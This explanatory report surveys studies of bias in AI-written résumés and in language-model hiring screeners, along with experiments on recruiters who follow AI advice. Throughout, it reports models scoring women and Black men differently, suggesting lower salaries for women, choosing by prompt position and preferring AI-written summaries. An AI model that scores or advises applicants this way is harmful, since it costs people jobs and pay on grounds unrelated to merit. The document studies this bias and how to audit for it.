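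The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the results. Such duties rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a program to guess from the remaining words whether a model had written each résumé for a man or a woman. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing between two equally common answers.

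An employer who deletes the names from AI-written résumés may therefore leave most of the information about gender in place. But the figure applies only to these documents and, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes, does not measure how well an employer could identify the gender of real applicants. Real people also describe themselves in different ways. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites earlier evidence that employers can infer gender from implicit signals in résumés, so anonymous applications were already imperfect before people used AI to write them.

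The scores depended on who usually does the job:

| Occupations | Women's scores compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% women | about 2.7% lower |
| Over 80% women | about 2.7% higher |
| All 98 occupations | almost no difference |

The overall average is close to zero because the penalties and advantages cancel out. But a woman who wants to be a carpenter gains nothing from an advantage in nursing, and a man who wants to be a nurse has the same problem. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), says that an AI system can seem fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That is probably a little too strong, because some occupations between the two extremes should have hardly any gap. Still, an audit that reported only the average would miss the gaps at both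 ends.

The researchers also simulated a first round of selection. In occupations where less than 10 percent of workers are women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. With 1,000 applicants of each gender, about 48 fewer women than men would pass.

A small gap in scores can produce a larger gap in selection when an employer uses a cutoff. Suppose men's scores range evenly from 50 to 100 and the employer interviews everyone above 75. Half the men pass. If every woman's score is 2.7 percent lower than a matching man's, about 46 percent of women pass. Now suppose the men's scores range evenly from only 70 to 90 and the cutoff is 80. Half the men still pass, but only 39 percent of women do. The same bias in scoring does more harm when the scores are closer together. An auditor therefore needs to know the employer's cutoff and how spread out the scores are, as well as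 the average gap.

### Separating the wording from the label

A woman in this experiment could lose points because of how the model described her or because the scoring model knew she was a woman. To separate the two, researchers can run a paired audit on each résumé. Here is how that works with invented scores:

| | Scored as a man's | Scored as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80 | 79 |
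| Résumé written for a woman | 79 | 78 |

The label lowers the score by one point when the text is identical (each row), and the wording lowers it by one point when the label is identical (each column). A woman who has AI write her résumé and is then screened by AI loses both points, scoring 78 where the man scores 80. Removing the label would recover only one of the two points.

The Bocconi researchers found that models could score the same document differently when its stated gender changed, and that the wording models had chosen for men and women also influenced the scores. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, likewise reported that the bias against women grew when models both wrote and screened the applications.

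The 2024 version of the paper summarized its results as discrimination against women, strongest in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. In the published 2026 version, the average gap in scores was almost zero, and women had an advantage in occupations where they were the large majority. The newer models may behave differently, but the result also depends on how the occupations are grouped. Elass (2024) registered gender differences in résumés and in screening rates as the main outcomes before the experiment, but the public entry did not mention cutoffs at 10 or 80 percent women. This omission doesn't mean the pattern is accidental, especially since the gap runs in opposite directions in the occupations with the fewest and the most women. Still, the exact size of each gap should be tested again with the same groups fixed beforehand.

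The résumés were also for invented people. When the researchers gave the models details of a candidate's education and experience, the résumés of men and women became more alike, presumably because the models had less to make up. A carpenter who pastes in a full work history should get a less stereotyped draft than one who types only "write me a résumé". The extra detail did not remove the bias in scoring, though, so applicants have more control over stereotypes in their drafts than over biased scoring.

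### Suggested salaries

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models in the PNAS study suggested salaries 1.6 percent lower for women than for comparable men. On a monthly salary of $5,000, the difference is about $79 a month, or roughly $950 a year. It could reach about $186 a month in occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women. These differences are far smaller than the actual pay gap and close to the 1 to 2.8 percent that Keita and colleagues found with matched résumés.

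*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction for salary negotiations. Across 80,000 requests to four models, every model recommended higher target salaries for men's names than for women's. The effect sizes ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the recommended salaries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man would be higher than one for a woman about 54 percent of the time with the least biased model and 65 percent with the most biased. The models also gave men a wider range of acceptable outcomes to negotiate over.

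Names do not always have this effect. The Bocconi researchers repeated their salary test in occupations with large pay gaps, using names instead of a stated gender. Five of the six models still suggested less for women, but GPT-5.4 tended to suggest more. An employer or jobseeker can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, even if both came out in the same year.

A low salary suggestion can reduce a woman's pay indirectly, if she treats it as an objective estimate and asks for less than the employer would have agreed to. She would then lose money without any biased decision by the employer. None of these experiments followed real negotiations, so the size of that loss is unknown.

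### Asking for neutrality or for preference

The Bocconi researchers also tried to correct the scores with instructions. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, and asking GPT-3 for an unbiased advertisement had a similarly small effect. Telling the models to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, whatever the occupation.

On a score of 80, the original penalty in the most male-dominated occupations would be about 2 points, and the correction would be over 16. This large overcorrection would put the woman applying for the carpentry job far ahead of an equally qualified man. It would also give a large bonus to women in nursing, where they already had an advantage. The models evidently could respond to an instruction about gender. The difference may arise because "favor women" specifies which way to move the score, while "be neutral" requires a model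 to detect its own bias and estimate the size.

Carrasco Farré tells SMC España that many companies rely on this kind of instruction to correct bias. An employer who adds one without comparing the scores before and after may change very little, or may replace a small disadvantage for women with a much larger one for men.

### Applications that copy the advertisement

Applicants often give a model the job advertisement and ask for a letter that suits it. Research presented in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, found that these applications take on the advertisement's bias. The carpenter advertisement describes a "leading" firm that wants a "confident" carpenter, so the letter may well describe the applicant as confident and eager to join a leading firm.

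A paired audit could miss this. If the model copies the same agentic words into Emily's letter and a man's, the two letters match and the audit finds no bias. But the advertisement's wording has still reached every application, and readers may react to it differently depending on who seems to have written the letter. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research in which women who used less feminine language in their cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. If that holds for letters written by AI, copying the firm's agentic tone could hurt Emily but not the man, even though their letters are identical.

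The copying could also help both of them. A screening program that looks for the advertisement's terms would probably score a letter higher for repeating them. Which effect is stronger would depend on whether a person or a program reads the letter first.

### When different wording costs someone a job

A model might describe one carpenter as "reliable and friendly" and another as "reliable and precise". The difference affects neither of them if the joinery firm has two vacancies and only checks for trade certificates, but it could decide who gets an interview if a program scores 200 applications for precision and the manager reads the top ten.

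Wording is more likely to matter when it changes what the person seems to have done. "Helped with staircases" and "ran staircase installations" might both come from a vague request about the same job, but only the second would support an application for foreman. Similarly, the 0.92 years missing from ChatGPT's résumés are more likely to matter when they put a candidate below an employer's minimum. A candidate with 4.5 years of experience would miss a five-year minimum that one with 5.4 years would meet, but both would meet a two-year minimum.

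The effect of a description also depends on the job. Warmth is a qualification for nursing, so a letter that stresses it may help a female nurse, while a male nurse's letter that doesn't mention it may leave out something useful. Counting communal words therefore can't show who is worse off. To find out, an auditor has to give both descriptions, under the same name, to the people or programs that make the decision and see whether the decision changes.

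People can also correct some documents more easily than others. Emily can add a missing year to her own résumé or delete a sentence about helping colleagues. She may never see her former boss's reference, and is even less likely to see the note a recruiter attaches when passing her on to a hiring manager. Keita and colleagues modeled such a note with a written recommendation of at most three sentences. In a text that short, a sentence about a friendly manner takes the place of one about skill, and the hiring manager may read nothing else before deciding whom to meet.

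## Why do audits of AI screening disagree about who is disadvantaged?

The joinery firm may also want a language model to sort job applications. Audits disagree about whether this would put men or women at a disadvantage.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that screening models preferred white-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85.1 percent of tests, and men's names to women's in 51.9 percent. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 résumés. Women scored higher than men, and Black men scored lowest. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested six models on their 332,044 Indian job postings and concluded that most favor men. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) tested 22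 models and found that all of them preferred women and nearly all also preferred whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

Three more audits also disagree about which gender is disadvantaged. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of ten models ranked men significantly lower than women in at least one industry. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reported that an older model favored men and most later ones favored women. In Mexico, *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) found that the favored gender varied with the job.

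| Audit | Models | Task | Signal | Jobs and country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity to the job description | First name | 9 mostly professional occupations, US |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score one résumé from 0 to 100 | Name | 20 entry-level jobs, US |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | 6 small open models | Choose one of two people, without résumés | "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" | All kinds of jobs, India |
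| Rozado | 22 chat models | Choose one of two résumés | First name | 70 professions, no particular country |
| Wang and colleagues (JobFair) | 10 chat models | Score three versions of a résumé, then rank them | Gender label | Healthcare, finance and construction, no particular country |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 chat models for gender, 14 for race | Say yes or no to one candidate | Name | 6,007 entry-level postings, US |
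| Cruz and colleagues | GPT-4o | Score ten résumés at a time from 1 to 10 | First name and gender label | 6 occupations, Mexico |

The headline figures also measure different things. The 85.1 percent is the share of tests in which white names had a statistically significant lead, however small. The GPT-3.5 figures are differences in average scores. Men and women differed by 0.45 points out of 100, and Black men scored 0.3 points below white men. Because the model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, a gap of 0.3 could mean that about one Black man in 17 lost five points. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would pass. Compared with similar white men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, white women 1.4 percentage points more likely and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely.

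### What else a name signals

Wilson and Caliskan tested models that turn text into embeddings rather than answer questions. A program compares the embedding of a job description with that of each résumé and keeps the most similar résumés. The researchers put different first names on 554 résumés, always with the surname Williams, and checked whose résumés ranked in the top 10 percent. With three models and nine occupations, this gave 27 tests for race and 27 for gender.

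One audit used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as its Black names, to imitate the American population. When the names were equally common, the result reversed, and the models preferred Black names in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent. Much of the original preference for white names may therefore have been a preference for familiar names.

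Which set of names is better depends on the question. The first set is closer to what would happen if an employer used these models, because real white applicants tend to have more common names. The second is closer to isolating race, but white names rare enough to match the Black ones include "Wilbert" and "Bennie", which may suggest an older man. The name counts are also imprecise, since the counts for "May" and "Hope" presumably include the month and the ordinary word.

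The length of the résumé also mattered. When the researchers cut each one down to a name and a job title, white names led in 62.9 percent of tests and Black names in 33.3 percent. In a text that short, the name is a large part of what the model compares. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) found that the direction of gender bias in such models varies with the model and the exact words. The models could still detect gender if the name were left out. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) found substantial information about gender in all nine embedding models tested, and some remained after the researchers removed gendered words from the biographies.

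JobFair, by Wang and colleagues, avoided names because they can also suggest class or nationality. It instead used otherwise identical résumés labeled "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female", plus a third version without a label. A label is clearer than a name, but few American or British applicants would put one on a résumé. In Rozado's experiment, adding a gender label to the names strengthened the existing preference for women, raising the share of women chosen from 56.9 to 58.9 percent.

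Comparing each group with a version that has no name or label can lead to confusing conclusions. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while a Claude model gave a well-qualified applicant a higher score with either name. *FAIRE* (2025) found that two models scored the original résumé higher, on average, than the versions for every racial group. An auditor who compares each group only with the original could report discrimination against every group, but comparing the groups with each other is more useful for applicants.

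### Scoring one applicant or choosing between two

Rozado gave each model a job description and asked it to choose between two suitable résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose women 56.9 percent of the time. But when the same models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible, and not statistically significant for any single model.

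These two results are compatible. Suppose a model would give each of two carpenters 8 out of 10. If the joinery firm interviews everyone who scores at least 8, both get an interview. If it asks the model to name the better one, a preference too weak to change a score can determine which carpenter is chosen. A test that forces a choice between equals is good at detecting a slight preference, but it provides little evidence about what happens when one candidate is clearly stronger.

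Asking a model to choose between two people also introduces a bias toward the one listed first. The models picked the first résumé in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time, a larger effect than their preference for women. Rozado canceled out this bias by putting each gender first equally often. An auditor who always put the man first could mistake the order effect for a preference for men.

This matters a great deal for the Indian study, in which Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave each model a job posting and asked it to choose between two equally qualified applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X. As a check, they reversed the order of the applicants. The last column averages the results from the two orders.

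| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Ministral almost always chose by position, which made it look like the most sexist model in the original order. Even in that order, three models favored men and three favored women, so the results don't support the study's conclusion that most models favor men. Averaged over both orders and all six models, women won 60 percent of the time, close to Rozado's 56.9 percent, so most of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears.

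A model can choose women as often as men and still steer them toward worse-paid work. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cutoff so that it chose women for half the jobs, then compared the advertised wages. Five of the six models chose women for jobs that paid about 9 to 57 percent less than the jobs for which they chose men.

The two applicants differed only in their titles and their positions in the prompt. The sensible response would have been to decline to choose, but Llama 3.1 did so for about 6 percent of postings and the other models for 1.5 percent or less.

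### Giving the recruiter a personality

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also gave Llama 3.1 a personality before asking it to choose. They used descriptions from earlier research of someone high or low in each of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. Without a personality, the model chose women for 41 percent of the jobs.

| Trait | Women chosen, high in the trait | Women chosen, low in the trait |
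|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 95.4% | 26.4% |
| Agreeableness | 78.6% | 11.0% |
| Extraversion | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| Emotional stability | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Conscientiousness | 23.1% | 47.8% |

A few sentences about openness or agreeableness reversed the direction of the result. This effect is larger than most of the differences between models in other audits. If one employer's system prompt describes an "open-minded" recruiter and another's describes a "meticulous" one, an audit of the first product may provide little information about the second, even though both use the same model. The researchers tested only one small model, though, so newer and larger ones may be affected less.

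The figures exclude refusals, which also depended on the personality. The disagreeable recruiter declined to choose for 64 percent of postings, often on the grounds that choosing by gender would be discriminatory, so out of 100 postings it would choose a man for about 32 and a woman for about 4. The careless recruiter declined for 27 percent, sometimes with remarks like "Can't be bothered."

When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs so that women got half the jobs, the disagreeable recruiter relied less on stereotypes about who does which job. Their measure of this, the share of women who would have to change occupations for men and women to have the same spread of jobs, fell from about 25 percent to 14 percent. They suggest that the ordinary model's agreeableness contributes to its stereotypes. That is possible, but the disagreeable recruiter answered only about a third of the postings,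 and those may not have been typical of the whole set.

In another test, the model had to recommend the candidate a historical figure would have chosen. When that figure was Mary Wollstonecraft, an early advocate of women's rights, the model recommended women more than 95 percent of the time.

### Did developers overcorrect?

Changes in the models could explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues gave each model a real job posting and an invented candidate, and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, recommended interviewing men 1.92 percentage points more often than women with identical profiles. Ten of the 12 models released from 2024 to 2026 favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favored white candidates, by 2.12 points, while the later models either favored Black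 candidates or showed no clear gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced a bias from its training data, and that developers then overcorrected when they used post-training to remove such biases. The four models from 2026 have small gaps, from 0.67 points in favor of women to 0.11 in favor of men. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the methods have since improved.

JobFair had offered evidence for overcorrection two years earlier. Wang and colleagues took 300 real résumés and had each model score the male, female and unlabeled versions from 0 to 10. They converted the scores into ranks, giving tied versions the average of the ranks they occupied. If the female version gets 8 and the other two get 7, it ranks first and the others each rank 2.5. All ten models ranked women above men on average.

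The researchers also cut the résumés to roughly 10, 40 and 60 percent of their content. A model that uses gender to infer missing qualifications should rely on gender more when a résumé contains less information. For eight of the ten models, the gap did not change significantly, so the researchers concluded that it reflected a fixed preference. Training that rewarded favorable treatment of women could produce such a preference, but the researchers did not test any model before post-training, so they could not show that this training caused it.

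The timing is a problem for the theory. In JobFair, a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was among the two models most biased against men, and An and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 favored women. The only model on the "before" side of the reversal therefore gives opposite results in different audits. The researchers may have used different versions. The results may also differ because the audits compare candidates at different cutoffs. GPT-3.5 said yes to 91 percent of the candidates in the test by Gao and colleagues, so that gap reflects who falls in the bottom tenth, while the 80-point cutoff separates out the top third. A model could favor men in one comparison and women in the other.

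Gao and colleagues also argue that a single mechanism probably changed how models treat both gender and race, since models that favor women tend to favor Black candidates too. But the correlation between the published gender and race gaps comes almost entirely from GPT-3.5. It is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, and about zero when GPT-3.5 is excluded.

The most direct test of whether post-training creates a preference for women is to compare models before and after it. In the ten-model experiment by Bone and colleagues, post-training shifted choices toward women only slightly on average, and the base version of Olmo already favored them. Post-training may have created the preference in some models, but it can't fully explain it.

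Later work by An and colleagues added four models from 2024, all of which favored women. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary of that work, gives overcompensation and the opinions that dominate internet text as likely causes. The earlier GPT-3.5 experiment offers weak evidence for the second cause. Women had a larger advantage when the applicants came from California or New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. This suggests that the model may have picked up social attitudes from its training text, although the comparison covers only five states. Wang and colleagues raise a different possibility, that the models react to political views they associate with men rather than to gender itself.

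Stereotypes about occupations also play a part. The models Rozado tested chose the woman more often in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48). A correction that simply favored women should instead help them about equally in every job. Women had an advantage in all 70 professions, and it was statistically significant in all but carpentry. In JobFair, several models penalized men most in healthcare. A general preference for women, whatever its source, combined with ordinary job stereotypes would fit these results.

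### How averages hide opposite gaps

If a model favors men for some jobs and women for others, the overall result depends on which jobs the auditor includes. Suppose a staffing agency screens 100 men and 100 women for carpentry, and the same numbers for nursing. If the model favors men for carpentry and women for nursing by the same amount, an audit of both jobs would find no overall gap, but an audit of carpentry alone would find that women are disadvantaged.

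| Job | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Nurse | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 85 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 1.00 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators use, a selection process deserves scrutiny if one group's pass rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. The agency fails this test for both jobs but looks perfectly fair when an auditor combines their results.

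The mix of jobs can also determine which group appears disadvantaged. If the agency fills three nursing jobs for every carpentry job, with the same number of applicants for each job, 46 percent of women and 39 percent of men pass. If it fills three carpentry jobs for every nursing job, 39 percent of women and 46 percent of men pass. Two careful audits of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they used different mixes of jobs. The Bocconi study of AI-written résumés shows that this is a practical problem, because opposite gaps in it almost canceled out.

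Opposite race gaps among men and women can also partly cancel when an audit combines the two groups. In the experiment by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored Black applicants only 0.07 points below white applicants overall, but it scored Black women 0.16 points above white women and Black men 0.30 points below white men. Wilson and Caliskan also found Black men worst off, with white men's names ahead of theirs in all 27 tests. Gao and colleagues report a single race gap for each model, combining men and women, so their finding that newer models tend to favor Black candidates does not rule out a penalty for Black men.

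The Mexican study shows how much the gap can vary between jobs within one model. Cruz and colleagues had GPT-4o score 2,350 invented résumés for each occupation, then score them again with the first name and stated gender changed.

| Occupation | Woman's résumé relabeled as a man's | Man's résumé relabeled as a woman's | Women in the original top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief financial officer | −0.11 | +0.07 | 60% |
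| Software developer | −0.06 | +0.09 | 49% |
| Truck driver | +0.15 | +0.07 | 47% |
| Nurse | −0.26 | +0.25 | 75% |
| Primary school teacher | −0.30 | +0.25 | 60% |
| Cleaning supervisor | −0.17 | +0.12 | 66% |

In five of the six occupations, a résumé scored higher when presented as a woman's than as a man's. Women's average advantage across all six was about 0.13 points out of 10, but it was twice that in nursing, and the average doesn't fit truck driving either. These small gaps had a visible effect on a shortlist. Women's résumés made up about half of those for nursing but three quarters of the top-scoring 2 percent.

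The truck-driver result is odd because résumés scored higher after a gender switch in either direction. The relabeled résumés were scored in a second round, in new groups of ten. Both gains would appear if GPT-4o scored truck drivers about 0.11 points higher in that round, whatever their gender, and took off about 0.04 points for being a woman. The evidence that it favors men for this job is therefore much weaker than the gain from relabeling women as men suggests on its own.

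Averages can conceal differences in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford-led study behind the findings on shared rejection described earlier, analyzed 4.2 million applications that went through the assessment company pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model compares their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. Some of the models screen applicants for more than one company. The software is not generative AI and does not read résumés.

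Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had earlier reported a similar pooled result. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately, as American guidelines require. Among the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 17.6 percent failed the rule for that group, and 10.6 percent still failed after the researchers corrected for the chance failures expected in so many tests. The share was 16.7 percent for computing and mathematical jobs and 3.1 percent for sales jobs.

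Stanford HAI explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. In the pymetrics data, however, White applicants had the highest pass rate overall. Averaging large gaps in some positions with small ones in others seems to have made the overall disadvantage smaller without removing it. The positions with large gaps were also popular, and received about 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. Only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

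## How do the people and programs that read the output add bias?

A draft or a score has no effect on an applicant until a person or program acts on it. At the joinery firm, a manager might judge Emily's cover letter unaided, follow the screening program's recommendation, or let the program decide. The program may be scoring text that another model wrote. An auditor checking for bias also reads the output, and can misjudge which group a face or name belongs to.

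### When readers know that an applicant used AI

*The AI judgment penalty* describes a study by Code For Good Now, the consultancy Chatoo founded, on whether people judge women more harshly than men for using AI. A nationally representative sample of 1,000 British adults read the same CV for a marketing job and learned that the candidate had used AI. Half saw the name Emily Clarke and half saw James Clarke. Readers were 22 percent more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One reader said James "just needed a bit of help putting it together", while another took Emily's use of AI as a sign that she might lack the skills for the job.

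Readers evidently reacted to the names, but AI may not be the reason. Chatoo describes no comparison group that read the CV without hearing about AI, and people might have trusted Emily less anyway. Suppose 20 percent of readers doubted James and 24.4 percent doubted Emily, which is 22 percent more. The last two rows of this invented example show two results that a comparison group could have produced:

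| Readers | Doubted James | Doubted Emily |
|---|---|---|
| Heard that AI helped | 20% | 24.4% |
| Heard nothing about AI, case A | 10% | 10% |
| Heard nothing about AI, case B | 10% | 14.4% |

In case A, Emily loses more trust than James does for using AI. In case B, both lose 10 points, and their use of AI does not contribute to the gap between them.

Chatoo's articles also give ratios without the percentages behind them, which makes it hard to judge whether a gap arose by chance. With about 500 readers per name, a ratio of 1.22 could mean 24.4 percent against 20, a gap that would arise by chance nearly one time in ten, or 48.8 percent against 40, which would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The most quoted result, that men of Generation Z were 3.5 times as likely to call Emily's CV weak, probably rests on only about 50 readers per name. *AI generated identical résumés for a man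 and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) adds that James's CV had a 97 percent approval rating and that 76 percent of respondents rated Emily's strong, but it is unclear whether these figures come from the same question.

The readers were members of the public, not recruiters, and Chatoo sells a training program on the problem the study describes. The result is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of a special penalty for women who use AI. A new study with one would be cheap to run.

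### When a recruiter follows an AI's advice

The evidence on people who choose candidates with an AI's help is much better. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 Americans from an online survey platform screen applicants for 16 jobs. In each round, participants saw five men's résumés and had four minutes to pick three for interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth, included partly to disguise the study's purpose, plainly lacked the qualifications.

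Participants first chose candidates without any advice. In three further rounds, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, although the researchers had set them. In one round, the recommendations were neutral. In another, they were moderately biased, favoring white candidates about as often as three real screening models did, or favoring the other group equally often. In the last, they were severely biased and recommended candidates from only one group.

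Because participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, one group always got two places and the other got one. The table shows how often white candidates got the two places. The high-paid jobs, such as construction manager, pay about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and the low-paid ones, such as housekeeper, about $30,000 to $35,000.

| AI's advice | High-paid jobs: advice favored white men | High-paid jobs: participants did | Low-paid jobs: advice favored white men | Low-paid jobs: participants did |
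|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for white men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against white men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for white men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, against white men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices were about as biased as the AI's. When it was severely biased, their choices were slightly less biased than the AI's.

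The 90 percent figure that most accounts of the study quote is a share of shortlists, not the share of chosen people who were white. If white men get two places in 90.4 percent of shortlists and one in the rest, each white candidate has a 95 percent chance of an interview and each of the others has 55 percent. Under the moderate bias, the chances are 87.5 and 62.5 percent, a ratio of 0.71, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Without advice, everyone's chance was about 75 percent.

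Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in training. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13 percent in this group. For high-paid jobs, taking the test first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates by about 13 percent. In comparisons with Asian candidates, the main change was a similar fall in the preference for them in low-paid jobs. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test seems to have changed which groups people linked with which jobs, rather than how closely they followed the AI.

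Skepticism about the advice helped only some of the time. When severely biased advice matched common stereotypes about race and status, the choices of participants who called the advice unimportant barely changed, but they changed by 49 percent on average when the advice contradicted those stereotypes. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

The experiment probably exaggerates how far a careful recruiter would follow an AI. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate, and no real person lost a job. Participants were also sometimes inattentive. They picked the unqualified man in 15 percent of the original trials, and Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials.

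Professionals were not much better at spotting bad advice, though. In an experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, whether it was fair or discriminatory. That rate can't be compared directly with the 90 percent, because it depends on how often the professionals would have made the same choice unaided.

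Following an AI's advice can also reduce bias if the advice is fairer than the reader's own judgment. European Commission (2025) reports that a fair AI reduced but did not eliminate gender bias in these decisions. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024) describes two field experiments on recruitment in the technology sector and reports that showing evaluators an AI's scores closed a gap that had put women at a disadvantage.

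### Can a rule that requires human review catch this?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers who, according to *Better together*, should be able to understand and respond to anomalies in a high-risk system's output. In Britain, the law firm Kingsley Napley notes that since February 5, 2026, employers may use automated decisions if they provide safeguards and a right to challenge them. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the regulator requires that the person have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

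Many employers seem to fail this test without realizing it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many were probably relying on fully automated decisions. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, speed and review conflicted most when employers rejected people. One company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 posts. Reading them all would take one person more than four working weeks at one minute each, roughly the time Wilson and colleagues allowed per qualified résumé.

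But passing the test would not solve the problem. Wilson's participants could see every résumé and were free to ignore the AI, yet they still reproduced its bias and had no way to notice it. A shortlist of two white men and one Black man looks ordinary, and the bias appears only across many shortlists. Suppose an AI favors white candidates in 74 percent of shortlists. After ten shortlists, a reviewer would expect to have seen about seven that favor white candidates, but a fair AI would produce seven or more about 17 percent of the time. After 50, the expected number is 37, which a fair AI would reach less than one time in 1,000. A recruiter who fills three vacancies a year will never see enough shortlists to tell, and one who sees hundreds will notice only by counting.

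Human reviewers can still catch errors that are visible in a single applicant's file, such as a trade certificate that the program overlooked. To address bias between groups, a rule would have to make someone responsible for each group's overall results as well as for the individual decisions.

### When one model scores another's writing

Language models also favor some kinds of writing over others. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) removed the summary at the top of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They had a model write a new summary from the rest of each résumé, then gave the same model only the two summaries and asked it to pick the stronger one.

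The measure of self-preference is

self-preference = share of pairs in which the model picks its own text − share in which it picks the other text

A score of 0 means no preference. Most of the larger models scored above 90 percent, although some of that preference could be because their own versions were better written. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similar features, the larger models still scored between 67 and 82 percent. A score of 82 percent means that a model picks its own version 91 times out of 100.

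Counts like these can't fully measure how good writing is, as the audits of job advertisements showed, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge a sample of pairs for three of the models. All three models tended to choose their own summary even where people preferred the human one. When the models only polished an existing summary, which is closer to what many applicants do, the adjusted scores of the larger models fell to between 47 and 69 percent.

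"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of this bias. The adjusted scores were far smaller when the rival text came from another model rather than a person, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. None of the three models significantly preferred its own text to another model's when its choices were compared with people's. Applicants therefore seem to gain mainly from using any capable AI, and much less from guessing which one the employer uses.

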